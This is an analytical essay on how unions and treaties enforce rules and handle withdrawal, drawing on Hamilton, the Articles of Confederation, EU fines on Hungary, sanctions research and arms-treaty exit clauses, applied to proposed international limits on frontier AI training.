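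The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar scheme for the climate. According to *A new model for climate treaties* (2014), from the research institute IIASA, members of his "climate club" would agree on a carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from nonmembers. With a uniform tariff, customs officials don't have to estimate how much carbon went into each product. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus found that without penalties on outsiders, the only stable coalitions were those that made minimal emissions cuts. With small trade penalties, a large coalition that made deep cuts became stable. Peterson's *Climate Club*, a proposal that draws on this work, reports that a 4 percent tariff could secure high participation at carbon prices of up to $50 a ton.

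These results come from a simulation, and real outsiders might retaliate with tariffs of their own. The penalty must also grow with the sacrifice membership requires. A 4 percent tariff may persuade a government to accept a moderate carbon price, but it would do little to deter one that expected to gain lasting military superiority by staying out. To deter that government, a club would need to withhold something it could not easily do without.

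### Experiments on choosing to face sanctions

People may not want to submit to sanctions even when sanctions would help everyone. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in 2006 with 84 participants in groups of twelve. In each of thirty rounds, everyone chose between two settings and received 20 tokens to keep or put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the people in that setting. With all twelve in one setting, each contributed token returned only 0.13 to its owner but 1.6 to the group, the same kind of dilemma as in Barrett's model.

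One setting had no sanctions. In the other, participants saw what each person had contributed and could spend further tokens on rewards or punishments. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Participants were reluctant to enter this setting at first, but 93 percent chose it in the final round. Those who did contributed an average of 19.3 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the other setting, and earned 51.4, compared with 41.9.

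Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European countries. In five of the seven laboratories, the results met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64 percent of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and earnings in both Oxford and Warsaw were not reliably higher with sanctions than without. The researchers dropped planned sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi because of the pandemic, so the study did not test whether people outside Europe would choose the same way.

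The finding is encouraging for voluntary unions, because participants overcame their reluctance without being forced and punished one another without a central authority. But the experiment did not allow outsiders to free ride. Only people in the sanctioning setting shared its pool, whereas a state that refuses to join a climate treaty or a ban on dangerous research still benefits from its members' restraint. The experiment is therefore better evidence for clubs that can exclude outsiders than for agreements that protect everyone.

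The participants could also compare average earnings in the two settings and switch every round, so a bad choice cost them little. They were anonymous and had equal resources, which made it hard to take revenge on a particular person. Governments, however, know who has imposed sanctions on them, and the most powerful can retaliate. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* notes that punishment is widely thought to be very difficult to implement in international agreements.

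## Enforcing rules on states or on people and firms

Alexander Hamilton argued in 1787 that the American union should make laws that applied to people instead of states, because governments are difficult to punish. He wrote his essays to campaign for the new Constitution, but they clearly explain why a federation might enforce rules that a league cannot.

Hamilton's *The Insufficiency of the Present Confederation to Preserve the Union* starts from the claim that a law without a penalty is only advice. A union can impose penalties through courts and their officers, or through an army. Courts work on individuals, because an officer can arrest a person or seize a cargo. A court can also rule against a state, but if the state ignores the ruling, the only remedy left is force. A union that legislates only for states must therefore either go to war over a serious breach or leave it unpunished.

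Three days later, in *The Federalist 16* (1787), Hamilton considered what would happen if such a union did use force. Several states would usually be in breach at once, and they would defend one another. A large state could win over its neighbours or call in a foreign power. Congress would often be unable to tell whether a state that had not paid was unwilling to pay or too poor. The union could not afford an army big enough to control the largest states, and such an army, if it existed, could rule the country. But Hamilton expected the Confederation to decay before it came to war. The states that obeyed would stop obeying rather than fight the ones that did not, until "the guilt of all would thus become the security of all".

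A hostile state could obstruct federal officers too, so force might still be necessary, but Hamilton replied that the state would have to act openly. If a measure needs a state legislature's help, the legislature can defeat it by doing nothing, or by passing a weak law and pleading hardship. If federal officers apply the measure directly to citizens, the state has to stop them where judges and voters can see it breaking the law. For example, a government that dislikes a treaty's rule on laboratory safety can leave its own inspectorate short of staff, but if the rule were a federal law, the government would have to turn federal inspectors away.

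Hamilton thought a league could work for limited purposes if the treaty settled every detail in advance and left "nothing to future discretion". A union that governs a fast-changing technology can't do that because it has to keep making new decisions.

### What the American states paid

Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress raised money and troops by requisition, assigning each state a quota. Each state could meet its quota however it wished, as Besharov (2001) explains in a review of *Collective Action under the Articles of Confederation*. Congress could not tax anyone itself and had no means of punishing a state that fell short.

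Estimates of how much the states paid differ widely. An article in the magazine *Financial History* (2017) puts the share paid at roughly 50 percent for 1781 and 1782. *Darkness Before Dawn*, a chapter from an older history, reports that Congress asked for $10 million in 1782 and 1783 and had received less than $1.5 million by the end of 1783. Much of the difference probably comes from the form of payment. According to *The Central Government Encountered Difficulties*, the states paid more than half of what Congress requested in paper money, but only about 15 percent of what it requested in gold and silver coin, which was scarce and which foreign lenders insisted on.

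The states' payment record got worse after the war. In 1785 Congress asked for $3 million. According to Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787*, about 30 percent was for running the government, another 30 percent was for foreign lenders, and the rest was for Americans who held government bonds. New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the request. The states paid only 2 percent of the August 1786 requisition, according to Financial History (2015).

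Dougherty and Cain (1997), in *Marginal cost sharing and the Articles of Confederation*, attribute the shortfall to free riding, because a rational state would not pay the share that the Articles intended. James Madison's explanation was slightly different. He thought distrust might stop every state from complying even if all of them were willing (quoted in Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010, *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences*). On that view, the states needed only assurance that the others would comply.

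Evidence on troops supports the free-riding explanation. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) compared both sides' theories with the record of troop requisitions and found that, with one important caveat, states behaved as the Federalists had claimed, contributing when the Continental army was protecting their own interests. Distrust of other states would not by itself produce that pattern, though it may have made matters worse or at least supplied an excuse. A chapter of Dougherty's *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (2009) opens with a complaint by Edmund Randolph, Virginia's governor, that every state used the probable default of the others as a "pretext".

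Some scholars judge the Confederation less harshly. Sobel (1999), in *In Defense of the Articles of Confederation and the Contribution Mechanism*, argues that requisitions should be compared with other taxes of the time. The states paid a larger share of what Congress requisitioned than they collected of the taxes they levied themselves, and a larger share than the new federal government at first collected of its taxes. Dougherty (2001), in *Defending the Articles of Confederation*, replies that states could contribute sizeable sums even under a deficient system, and that the test is whether the country got as much defence and other common goods as it needed.

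Sobel's comparison undermines the idea that the states were unusually disobedient taxpayers, but it doesn't show that Congress had enough money. Requisitions covered most of the routine cost of government after the war, yet Congress stopped paying interest on its French debt after 1785 and defaulted on the principal in 1787. Cain and Dougherty's *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (1999) shows that the states had the resources to fund a national army when indebted farmers in Massachusetts took up arms in 1786. But each state had an incentive to withhold its contribution.

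The states' best record was in retiring the paper dollars that Congress had printed during the war. *State Redemption of the Continental Dollar, 1779-1790* finds that from 1781 to 1789 the states as a whole stayed well ahead of Congress's schedule. The compliance was real, but by 1781 a Continental dollar was worth half a cent, so the case fits the warning by Downs and his colleagues that high compliance often reflects undemanding treaties.

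Congress also tried to raise its own revenue. In February 1781 it asked for the power to collect import duties, which required every state's consent, and Rhode Island effectively killed the proposal. A committee that included Hamilton and Madison proposed a 5 percent duty in March 1783, according to CSAC's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024). That duty never took effect either.

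The Constitution let the federal government collect revenue without going through the states. Congress could now tax and regulate trade, with an executive and courts to carry out its laws, and import duties became its main revenue. A state's refusal to pay, such as Connecticut's, did not excuse an importer from paying duty. Sobel's figures suggest that the early federal government was no better than the states had been at collecting the full amount due, but it gained a source of revenue that no state legislature could cut off by failing to act.

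### Courts without an army in the European Union

The European Union has no army or police force that could compel a member to obey, but the members' courts apply its law to people and firms. Its Court of Justice established this in two rulings. In 1963, a Dutch transport company, Van Gend en Loos, challenged a customs duty on a chemical imported from West Germany. The court held that the Treaty of Rome gave the company rights that Dutch judges had to protect, a principle known as direct effect. In 1964, in a case that began with an Italian's unpaid electricity bill, the court held that European law prevails over conflicting national law, a principle known as primacy.

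Together, the two principles solve part of Hamilton's problem. A firm can sue in an ordinary national court, and the national judge can ask the Court of Justice what European law requires and apply the answer. A government that disobeys defies its own judges, which is politically harder than defying a foreign body. In competition cases, the European Commission, the Union's executive, can also fine firms directly, up to 10 percent of their annual turnover.

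Enforcing Union law through national courts depends on judges continuing to cooperate. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court declared that a Court of Justice ruling on central bank bond purchases exceeded the Union's powers, although the dispute ended without an open break. Private lawsuits also need someone with a reason to sue, such as an importer who has overpaid. A dangerous laboratory experiment may have no identifiable victim until something goes wrong, so a safety rule would need public inspectors even if it had direct effect.

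When a national government refuses to comply, the Union has to act against the state. The Commission exchanges letters with the government and may then sue. If the government ignores the judgment, the Commission can bring a second case and ask for a fine under Article 260 of the Union's treaty. JURIST's *European Commission to collect €200M fine from Hungary for migrant policy breaches* (2024) describes this procedure. If the state doesn't pay, the Commission can deduct the money from European subsidies. Telex's *European Commission responds to Orbán's 'rebellion' against Migration and Solidarity Pact* (2025) notes that reaching this last stage can take years.

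In December 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had denied asylum seekers fair treatment. Hungary had made them apply at its consulate in Belgrade and rejected the vast majority. It did not comply with the ruling, so in June 2024 the court fined it €200 million, plus €1 million for every day of delay. DW's *Hungary fined €200 million by ECJ for breaking asylum rules* (2024) quotes the judges, who called the breach "unprecedented and extremely serious". Viktor Orbán's government refused to pay, and that September the Commission began deducting the money from funds meant for Hungary, as ABC News reported. By July 2026 the total was almost €1 billion, according to Zsiros (2026), in *Hungary's Magyar demands migration fine refund from EU*.

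The Union collected the fine but did not get compliance. The daily penalty comes to €365 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of Hungary's GDP, and Orbán evidently thought the policy was worth more than that. Voters removed him in April 2026, but his successor, Péter Magyar, also wanted to keep migrants out. Magyar called the fine unacceptable, asked for the money back, and pointed out that the Union's next seven-year budget needs unanimous approval. A member that the Union is punishing can use its veto to bargain.

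In September the two sides were considering whether Hungary could satisfy the court by letting two temporary laws lapse, though experts quoted in Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026) doubted it. On 2 December, almost six years after the first judgment, a member of parliament from Magyar's party said the fine could end soon, while Brussels still insisted on full compliance, according to Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026).

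The case also shows that Hamilton overstated his argument. He thought that only soldiers could enforce a ruling against a state, but the Commission collected nearly €1 billion without any. It could do so because it already held money that Hungary expected to receive. In the 1780s the money was supposed to flow from the states to Congress, so Congress had nothing to withhold. Withholding money would be less effective against a rich member that gets little from the common budget, and it would stop working on a member that left.

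### How large a penalty must be

A simple condition, familiar from the economics of crime, gives the size of penalty that would deter a breach. Let g be what the violator gains, q the chance that others detect the breach, and F the penalty. The expected penalty is q × F, so a violator that cares only about the expected result is deterred when

q × F ≥ g.

In the twenty-state example of Barrett's model, a state that secretly abandons restraint while the others continue saves 3.5 and loses 1, for a net gain of 2.5. To deter this, the penalty must be at least 5 if inspectors catch half of all such breaches, or at least 2.5 if they catch every one.

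This assumes that the others can still punish the violator when they catch it. That is reasonable for a customs duty, but not for a technology that could make the violator much stronger than the others. Let s be the chance that punishment is still possible after the breach. The condition becomes q × s × F ≥ g. If s is 0.2, the penalty must be at least 25, five times the previous minimum.

| Chance of detection (q) | Chance that punishment is still possible (s) | Smallest penalty that deters a gain of 2.5 |
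| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 25 |

States may be unable to impose a penalty of 25. Full cooperation among the twenty states is worth 16.5 to each, so losing all the treaty's benefits would deter a violator if the required penalty were 5, but not if it were 25. A fast shift in power is likely to raise g as well, because the violator cheats to gain the same advantage that would protect it from punishment. As s approaches zero, the required penalty grows without limit.

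The timing of detection therefore matters as much as its reliability. In the table, inspectors who catch 90 percent of breaches too late to do much about them need a penalty more than twice as large as inspectors who catch half of them early. Hungary's fine came three and a half years after the judgment it was meant to enforce. The Union could still penalize Hungary after that delay, but a similar delay could defeat a ban on building a decisive weapon. That risk is why the Baruch Plan, the American plan for atomic energy in 1946, would have denied violators a veto over their punishment, and why some draft AI treaties raise the possibility of using force.

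The condition also supports Hamilton's case in a way he did not mention. A country might gain military dominance from a forbidden project, but the engineers and managers who carry it out would gain only salaries, shares or prestige, which are small compared with the threat of prison or the loss of a licence. A union that can punish individuals therefore needs much smaller penalties than one that must outweigh a nation's gain. This advantage disappears if the national government backs the project and protects the people working on it.

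### What coalitions use instead

A voluntary coalition usually has no courts that can send officers to enforce rulings against violators, so its members rely on reciprocity, reputation, sanctions and the threat of withholding benefits.

Reciprocity means that when one party breaks an agreement, the others stop keeping their side. It works well in trade. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them the following year. The European Union was ready to put tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003. The European threat was credible because governments can raise a tariff quickly and aim it at politically sensitive products. Reciprocity is less attractive when the agreement restricts a dangerous activity. If a state resumes risky research, its partners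 can resume theirs too, but this adds to the danger they wanted to avoid.

Hamilton doubted that concern for reputation would make states keep their promises. He argued that people feel less shame when they share the blame for a bad action, and that the European alliances of the early eighteenth century were "scarcely formed before they were broken". But the political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell found in 2000 that when war tested alliances between 1816 and 1944, states did what their treaties specifically required about three-quarters of the time. Governments presumably avoid signing alliances that they expect to break, so the figure doesn't show that reputation alone made them comply. It does show that states often keep promises without an enforcer. A one-in-four chance of default is still a large risk if a single default could be irreversible.

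Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott studied 204 episodes of economic sanctions from the First World War to 2000 in the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), the best-known source of evidence on the subject. They judged sanctions at least partly successful in 34 percent of cases. The rate was 51 percent when the aim was a modest change of policy, such as the release of a prisoner, 31 percent when it was to weaken a country's military, and 21 percent when it was to stop a military adventure. Sanctions tended to work better against friends and close trading partners, which have more to lose, than against enemies.

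Even these figures may overstate how often sanctions work. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He concluded that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. His standard was stricter, since he gave sanctions no credit when force was also involved. Counting only imposed sanctions, however, misses some successes in which a threat was enough to change a government's mind. Neither correction changes the pattern that matters here. A demand to give up a decisive technology is much closer to a demand for military concessions than to a demand to release a prisoner.

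Withholding benefits can put more at stake than a fine. While Hungary was losing €1 million a day over asylum, the Union was also withholding much larger sums over corruption and the rule of law. In May 2026 Magyar and the Commission's president agreed to unlock €16.4 billion if Hungary completed a series of reforms. Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026) reported that by October the Union had lifted its anti-corruption funding curbs and freed €4.2 billion. Orbán had gone without most of this money rather than meet the Union's conditions. The money probably helped to secure the reforms, but the change came only after an election, and Hungarians had many reasons to vote as they did.

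A coalition could also withhold supplies, markets or knowledge from a violator, but it has the most leverage before the violator has found substitutes or built what it wanted.

### Whose orders the soldiers follow

A federation also depends on obedience. Its courts can rule against a governor, but judges do not command troops, and most of the people who carry out its laws live in the member states and may sympathise with their neighbours. Hamilton argued that direct federal law makes armed conflict less likely, because ordinary violators are individuals and a state that wants to block the law must resist it openly. He admitted that no constitution could prevent the "mortal feuds" that sometimes spread through a whole nation.

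Within a few years, the new American government needed soldiers to enforce its laws. In 1794 farmers and distillers in western Pennsylvania violently resisted a federal tax on spirits, and President George Washington sent about 13,000 militiamen against them. The rebels dispersed without a battle. As Hamilton had predicted, the government faced individuals rather than a state, and Pennsylvania's own militia marched on the federal side. But Washington had little choice except to use state militias. If the governors had refused to supply them, the federal government could have done little to enforce its laws in the west.

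In 1957 the governor of Arkansas, Orval Faubus, openly defied a federal court order to admit nine Black students to a high school in Little Rock, using the state's National Guard to keep them out. President Dwight Eisenhower sent in army paratroopers and put the Arkansas Guard under federal command, with orders to protect the students. Eisenhower could do this because he had a much larger army than Faubus, the law let him take over the Guard, and the guardsmen obeyed. In 1861 the southern states had raised armies of their own, and the federal government needed four years of war to restore its authority.

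The European Union could not have done what Eisenhower did. Its members keep their own armies and police, so the Commission can withhold subsidies from Hungary but cannot replace its border officers. A federation formed to govern a powerful technology would face the same limit if its members kept their armed forces, whatever powers its constitution gave its courts. Even with a valid warrant, its inspectors could enter a military laboratory only if the soldiers guarding it let them in.

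## Leaving an agreement or a union

A government that no longer wants to follow a common rule can disobey it, as Hungary did, or leave the union that made it. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) explains that the legal consequences differ. A state that withdraws from a treaty has to announce it, and it breaks no law if it follows the treaty's procedure. The remaining members can impose the treaty's penalties on it only for breaches it committed while it belonged. Otherwise, they can only shut it out of benefits that they are able to withhold. By leaving, the state also gives up its vote and its say in future rules.

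### What the law allows

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may leave a treaty in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. In the sample of agreements used in Koremenos's *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), 70 percent had withdrawal provisions. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, had no withdrawal provision, escape clause or end date.

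Under Article 56, members of a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal may not leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then they must give twelve months' notice. The United Nations Charter doesn't mention withdrawal, partly because Germany, Italy and Japan had left the League of Nations in the 1930s. Indonesia left the UN anyway in 1965, but it returned the next year, and everyone agreed to call its absence a pause in cooperation. Helfer describes the same pattern among Soviet-bloc countries that left UN agencies in the 1950s. The ban on leaving didn't stop these countries, though some lawyers take their returns as proof that it is legally binding. Helfer doubts that prohibiting withdrawal is the best way to promote cooperation.

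A state can also argue that circumstances have changed, though Article 62 makes this very hard. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. Hungary tried this argument to escape a 1977 treaty on dams along the Danube, and the International Court of Justice rejected it in 1997. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that Article 62 might apply if a country outside such an agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. This argument would probably fail, because negotiators would discuss that danger, as Finke does, and their governments could hardly claim later that they had not foreseen it.

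Arms control treaties, such as the 1963 test ban, usually let a party withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The departing state normally has to describe those events publicly, but no one else has the authority to reject its judgment that they are extraordinary.

| Agreement | When a party may leave | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Extraordinary events | 3 months |
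| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Extraordinary events | 3 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Extraordinary events | 6 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Extraordinary events | 90 days |
| New START, 2010 | Extraordinary events | 3 months |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Any reason, after the first year | 1 year |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Any reason, after the first three years | 1 year |
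| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Any reason, but not before the end of 1936 | 2 years |

The modern weapons treaties have the shortest notice periods, although a sudden departure from one of them could do the most harm. These periods are also short by general standards. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed 86 international agreements, and Finke calculates that four months' notice would fall at the 28th percentile of that sample, so roughly seven in ten of the agreements require at least that much. Governments presumably want to be able to leave quickly when they think their survival might depend on it.

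### How a way out changes the promise

Helfer identifies two opposing effects of exit rights. If a proposed treaty includes a right to leave, more states will sign, and they may accept deeper commitments, because they can withdraw if it works out badly for them. Once the treaty is in force, the same right makes every promise less reliable, because states may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Partners who fear this will invest less in the arrangement.

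An example with invented numbers shows how both effects can operate in one agreement. Suppose a government has a 70 percent chance of gaining 4 from joining and a 30 percent chance of losing 10. If it could never leave, joining would be worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2, so it would refuse to sign. If it could leave early and limit the loss to 2, joining would be worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.2.

Suppose two governments are considering an agreement. The second has to spend 3 at the start, perhaps on closing laboratories, and gets back 5 only if the first stays. If the first will leave only when things go wrong, and so has a 70 percent chance of staying, the second can expect 0.7 × 5 − 3 = 0.5 and will sign. But if the first might also leave for convenience, and its chance of staying drops to 50 percent, the second can expect 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5 and will refuse. A good exit clause would permit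 a government to leave when things go wrong but deter it from leaving for convenience. The "extraordinary events" clause is meant to do this, but it relies on the departing state to say which kind of departure it is making.

A notice period is a cruder tool, but it doesn't depend on anyone being honest about their motives. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), citing Koremenos and Nau, summarises the theory that withdrawal clauses and long notice periods should both encourage states to join. A withdrawal clause protects a state if its circumstances change or other members leave, and a long notice period protects it from sudden opportunism by the others. In the example, though, a longer notice period would also raise the first government's loss above 2, and if the period were long enough, that government would not sign.

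States do use withdrawal clauses. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Since 1975 there had been about one every ten days. Many were routine, as when a state left an old convention to join its replacement. States had withdrawn from only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945. The count omits threats to withdraw, which can change a treaty even if no state leaves. Withdrawal is therefore a normal part of treaty practice, but the totals offer little evidence about the rare cases in which a powerful state leaves an agreement that others rely on for their security.

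### Leaving arms treaties

On 12 March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, in which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), it gave two reasons. One was Team Spirit, an American and South Korean military exercise that it called a nuclear war rehearsal. The other was a demand for special inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In June, after talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal a day before the three months were up. (Finke's appendix gives the notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty sets three.)

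In January 2003, North Korea lifted the suspension of its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and declared that only one day of its notice period remained. Many governments disputed this, and the treaty's members have never settled whether North Korea still belongs. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its nuclear weapons. The dispute over its legal status had almost no practical effect, because the governments that considered it still bound were not willing to use enough force to make it comply. The NPT also did not require North Korea to give up any reactor or reprocessing plant it had built while a member.

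The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was legally simpler. The treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles so that neither country could hope to survive a nuclear war it had started. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states. Russia called this a mistake but could not challenge the decision under the treaty. In response, the day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a separate treaty on nuclear warheads that had never come into force.

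In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the size and number of their battleships. None of them could end the treaty before 31 December 1936, and a party had to give two years' notice to end it, which would end it for all five. Japan gave notice in December 1934, in time to end the treaty on the earliest permitted date. It laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and commissioned it in December 1941, seven years after giving notice. Its rivals used those years to build battleships of their own. The treaty did not prevent the naval race, but its notice requirement meant that no party could openly start one without warning the others.

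New START, which capped American and Russian deployed nuclear warheads at 1,550 each, expired in February 2026 without either party having withdrawn. Its initial ten-year term began in 2011, and the parties used its single five-year extension in 2021. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation, accusing the United States of violations. The treaty had no suspension clause, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid but could not make Russia admit inspectors. When a treaty has a fixed end date and no extension left, governments can let it end by not negotiating a new one, which spares them the embarrassment of withdrawing.

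### Leaving and returning with each election

The Paris Agreement on climate change entered into force on 4 November 2016. Members had to stay for at least four years because they could not give notice of withdrawal for the first three, and notice took a year to take effect. President Donald Trump announced the American withdrawal in June 2017, but it could not take effect until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. Trump lost, and the United States rejoined 107 days after leaving.

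The Paris Agreement's four-year minimum kept the United States legally inside for nearly all of Trump's first term, but it didn't stop the government from changing its climate policy in 2017, because each country sets its own emissions target under the agreement. Trump gave notice again after returning to office in January 2025. The second withdrawal took effect a year later because the three-year waiting period before a country can give notice had already run out.

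The United States also left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026. The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if the country had paid its dues for the current year. The Trump administration gave the notice but left without paying what the WHO said it owed, and nobody could make it pay. That same month, Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 other international bodies and treaties, including the UN climate convention under which the Paris Agreement was adopted.

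Several of these bodies can function without the United States, though with less money, and a later president could rejoin most of them. A one-year notice period or a 107-day absence is therefore tolerable. Withdrawal from an agreement to hold back a decisive technology would be harder to reverse, because a government might use a single term outside the agreement to build the technology, and its successor could not undo that.

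### Unions that restrict leaving

The American Civil War settled in practice whether a state could leave the union, and the Supreme Court then addressed the question in *Texas v. White* (1869). The Confederate government of Texas had disposed of federal bonds to pay for the war, and the state's new government sued to recover them. It could bring the case directly to the Supreme Court only if Texas was a state of the union. The court held that Texas had never ceased to be one, because the Constitution had created "an indestructible Union, composed of indestructible States". A state could leave only "through revolution, or through consent of the States". By including revolution, the court came close to admitting that the army had decided the matter first. The ruling would have had no effect in Texas if the Confederacy had won.

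In 1995, Quebec's voters rejected independence by 50.6 to 49.4 percent, and the federal government then asked Canada's Supreme Court whether the province could have left on its own. In the *Quebec Secession Reference* (1998), the judges answered that neither Canadian nor international law gave it that right. But they added that if a clear majority voted to leave in answer to a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a duty to negotiate. They did not define a clear majority or explain what would happen if the talks broke down over debt or borders. They also acknowledged that an unlawful secession might succeed in practice if other countries recognised it.

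This approach has an advantage over both free exit and a flat ban. A province can't leave on its own decision, but the others can't ignore its wish to leave, so a discontented majority in the province has an alternative to rebellion. The approach depends on all sides preferring a long negotiation to a fight. It would also be slow, which matters if the province wants to leave so that it can do something dangerous quickly.

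A member state can leave the European Union without the others' consent. Under Article 50 of the Union's treaty, it gives notice and negotiates terms. If there is no deal after two years, its membership ends unless all the governments agree to extend the talks. Britain voted to leave in June 2016, gave notice in March 2017, asked for three extensions, and left on 31 January 2020. Nobody threatened force, but the British government estimated its share of the Union's outstanding bills at £35 billion to £39 billion, and Britain's official budget forecaster has estimated that leaving will reduce long-run productivity by about 4 percent. To avoid a hard border in Ireland, Britain also agreed that Northern Ireland would keep following many European rules on goods.

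The costs came mostly from losing access to a market that British firms had organised themselves around for decades. They did not stop Britain from leaving, but they may have discouraged others, since no other member has followed. A union that governs a technology could similarly make leaving expensive by giving its members something they come to rely on. This works best on a government that wants prosperity, since one that expects to gain military dominance by leaving may accept a loss of 4 percent.

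A state that secedes takes its territory and whatever is built on it. The American federal government had to fight for its forts in the South, and a federation might likewise have to fight for data centres it had placed in a member state. A state's capabilities when it leaves may therefore matter more than its legal right to leave.

### Notice periods and breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state that leaves or cheats needs to gain the capability the agreement was meant to prevent. If the state can't begin until its notice has expired, the others have the notice period plus the breakout time to react. In the past, the breakout time was usually much longer than the notice period. Japan gave two years' notice and then needed five more years to put the *Yamato* to sea. The United States installed its first interceptor missiles in Alaska two years after leaving the ABM Treaty. North Korea's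 nuclear test came more than three and a half years after its one-day notice, so giving the required three months' notice would have made little difference.

Finke considers an agreement for which this might not hold. Its members, the NATO countries and China, would limit the computing power used to train any AI model. Finke assumes, pessimistically, that the members could not shut down one another's development and that some countries outside the agreement would retain a modest ability to build frontier AI. Finke worries that an outsider that was well behind could acquire enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and start to build a data centre for them. The members would want to be free of the limit before the outsider caught up.

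How much time they have depends on how fast the outsider can build. Finke, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, puts the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre at 12 months. The quickest build of any frontier data centre so far took around 4 months, so Finke recommends 4 months' notice.

The recommendation leaves no slack. Let d be the time before the members notice the construction, N the notice period and B the outsider's building time. A member that gives notice at once is free of the limit by the time the outsider's data centre is ready only if d + N ≤ B. With d set at one month, the results are:

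| Notice period | Outsider builds in 4 months | Outsider builds in 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | Free just as it is ready | Free 8 months before |
| 4 months | Free 1 month after | Free 7 months before |
| 12 months | Free 9 months after | Free 1 month after |

A member with a comfortable lead could tolerate a one-month delay, but perhaps not a nine-month one. Finke adds that the right period would change if builders got faster, or if the members could track chips well enough to predict or prevent an outsider's expansion. With such tracking, they could give notice before construction began, and a longer period would do less harm.

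The calculation protects members from outsiders but does little to protect them from one another. The United States and China already have large data centres, which this kind of agreement would let them keep for other uses. Either could assemble data and plan a training run during its four months' notice, then start the run the day after the notice ended. Since it would not need to build anything, its breakout time would be the length of the run, perhaps a few months. The notice period would therefore provide much of the other members' warning. A member would want a long notice period if it feared its partners and a short one if it feared outsiders.

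### Giving up the capability before leaving

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that treats the departing member as the danger. Article XV lets a state withdraw over extraordinary events, but only after 12 months' notice. During that year, the state must help the others ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. After leaving, it remains subject to sabotage or even military attack if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

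Scher and Finke reach very different notice periods largely because they make different assumptions about outsiders. Under the draft treaty, members would stop any country from building superintelligence, so none should need to leave to stay ahead. In Finke's scenario, members can't reliably stop outsiders, and a member that had to wait a year and surrender its chips would be helpless against the rival that made it want to leave.

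It is doubtful whether a state under Article XV still has a right to leave. Withdrawal normally ends a state's duty to follow a treaty's rules, but the Vienna Convention lets a treaty provide otherwise. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a country withdraws. Obligations that outlast membership are therefore lawful in principle. But in the draft treaty, the prohibition that outlasts membership is the main purpose of the agreement. A state that left would escape its dues and administrative duties and lose any vote or seat it had, but the other members would still stop it from doing what it had presumably left to do.

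On withdrawal, the draft is closer to a binding federation than to a voluntary coalition, despite its withdrawal clause. Federations usually let a state that may not secede keep its representatives in the common legislature, but a state that withdrew under Article XV would remain under the prohibition with no formal say in how the members interpreted or changed it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they readily find in past withdrawal clauses, but defend them by arguing that no country, inside or outside the agreement, can be allowed to create superintelligence. If that premise is right, it is an argument against any right to leave, and the draft might as well be explicit about that.

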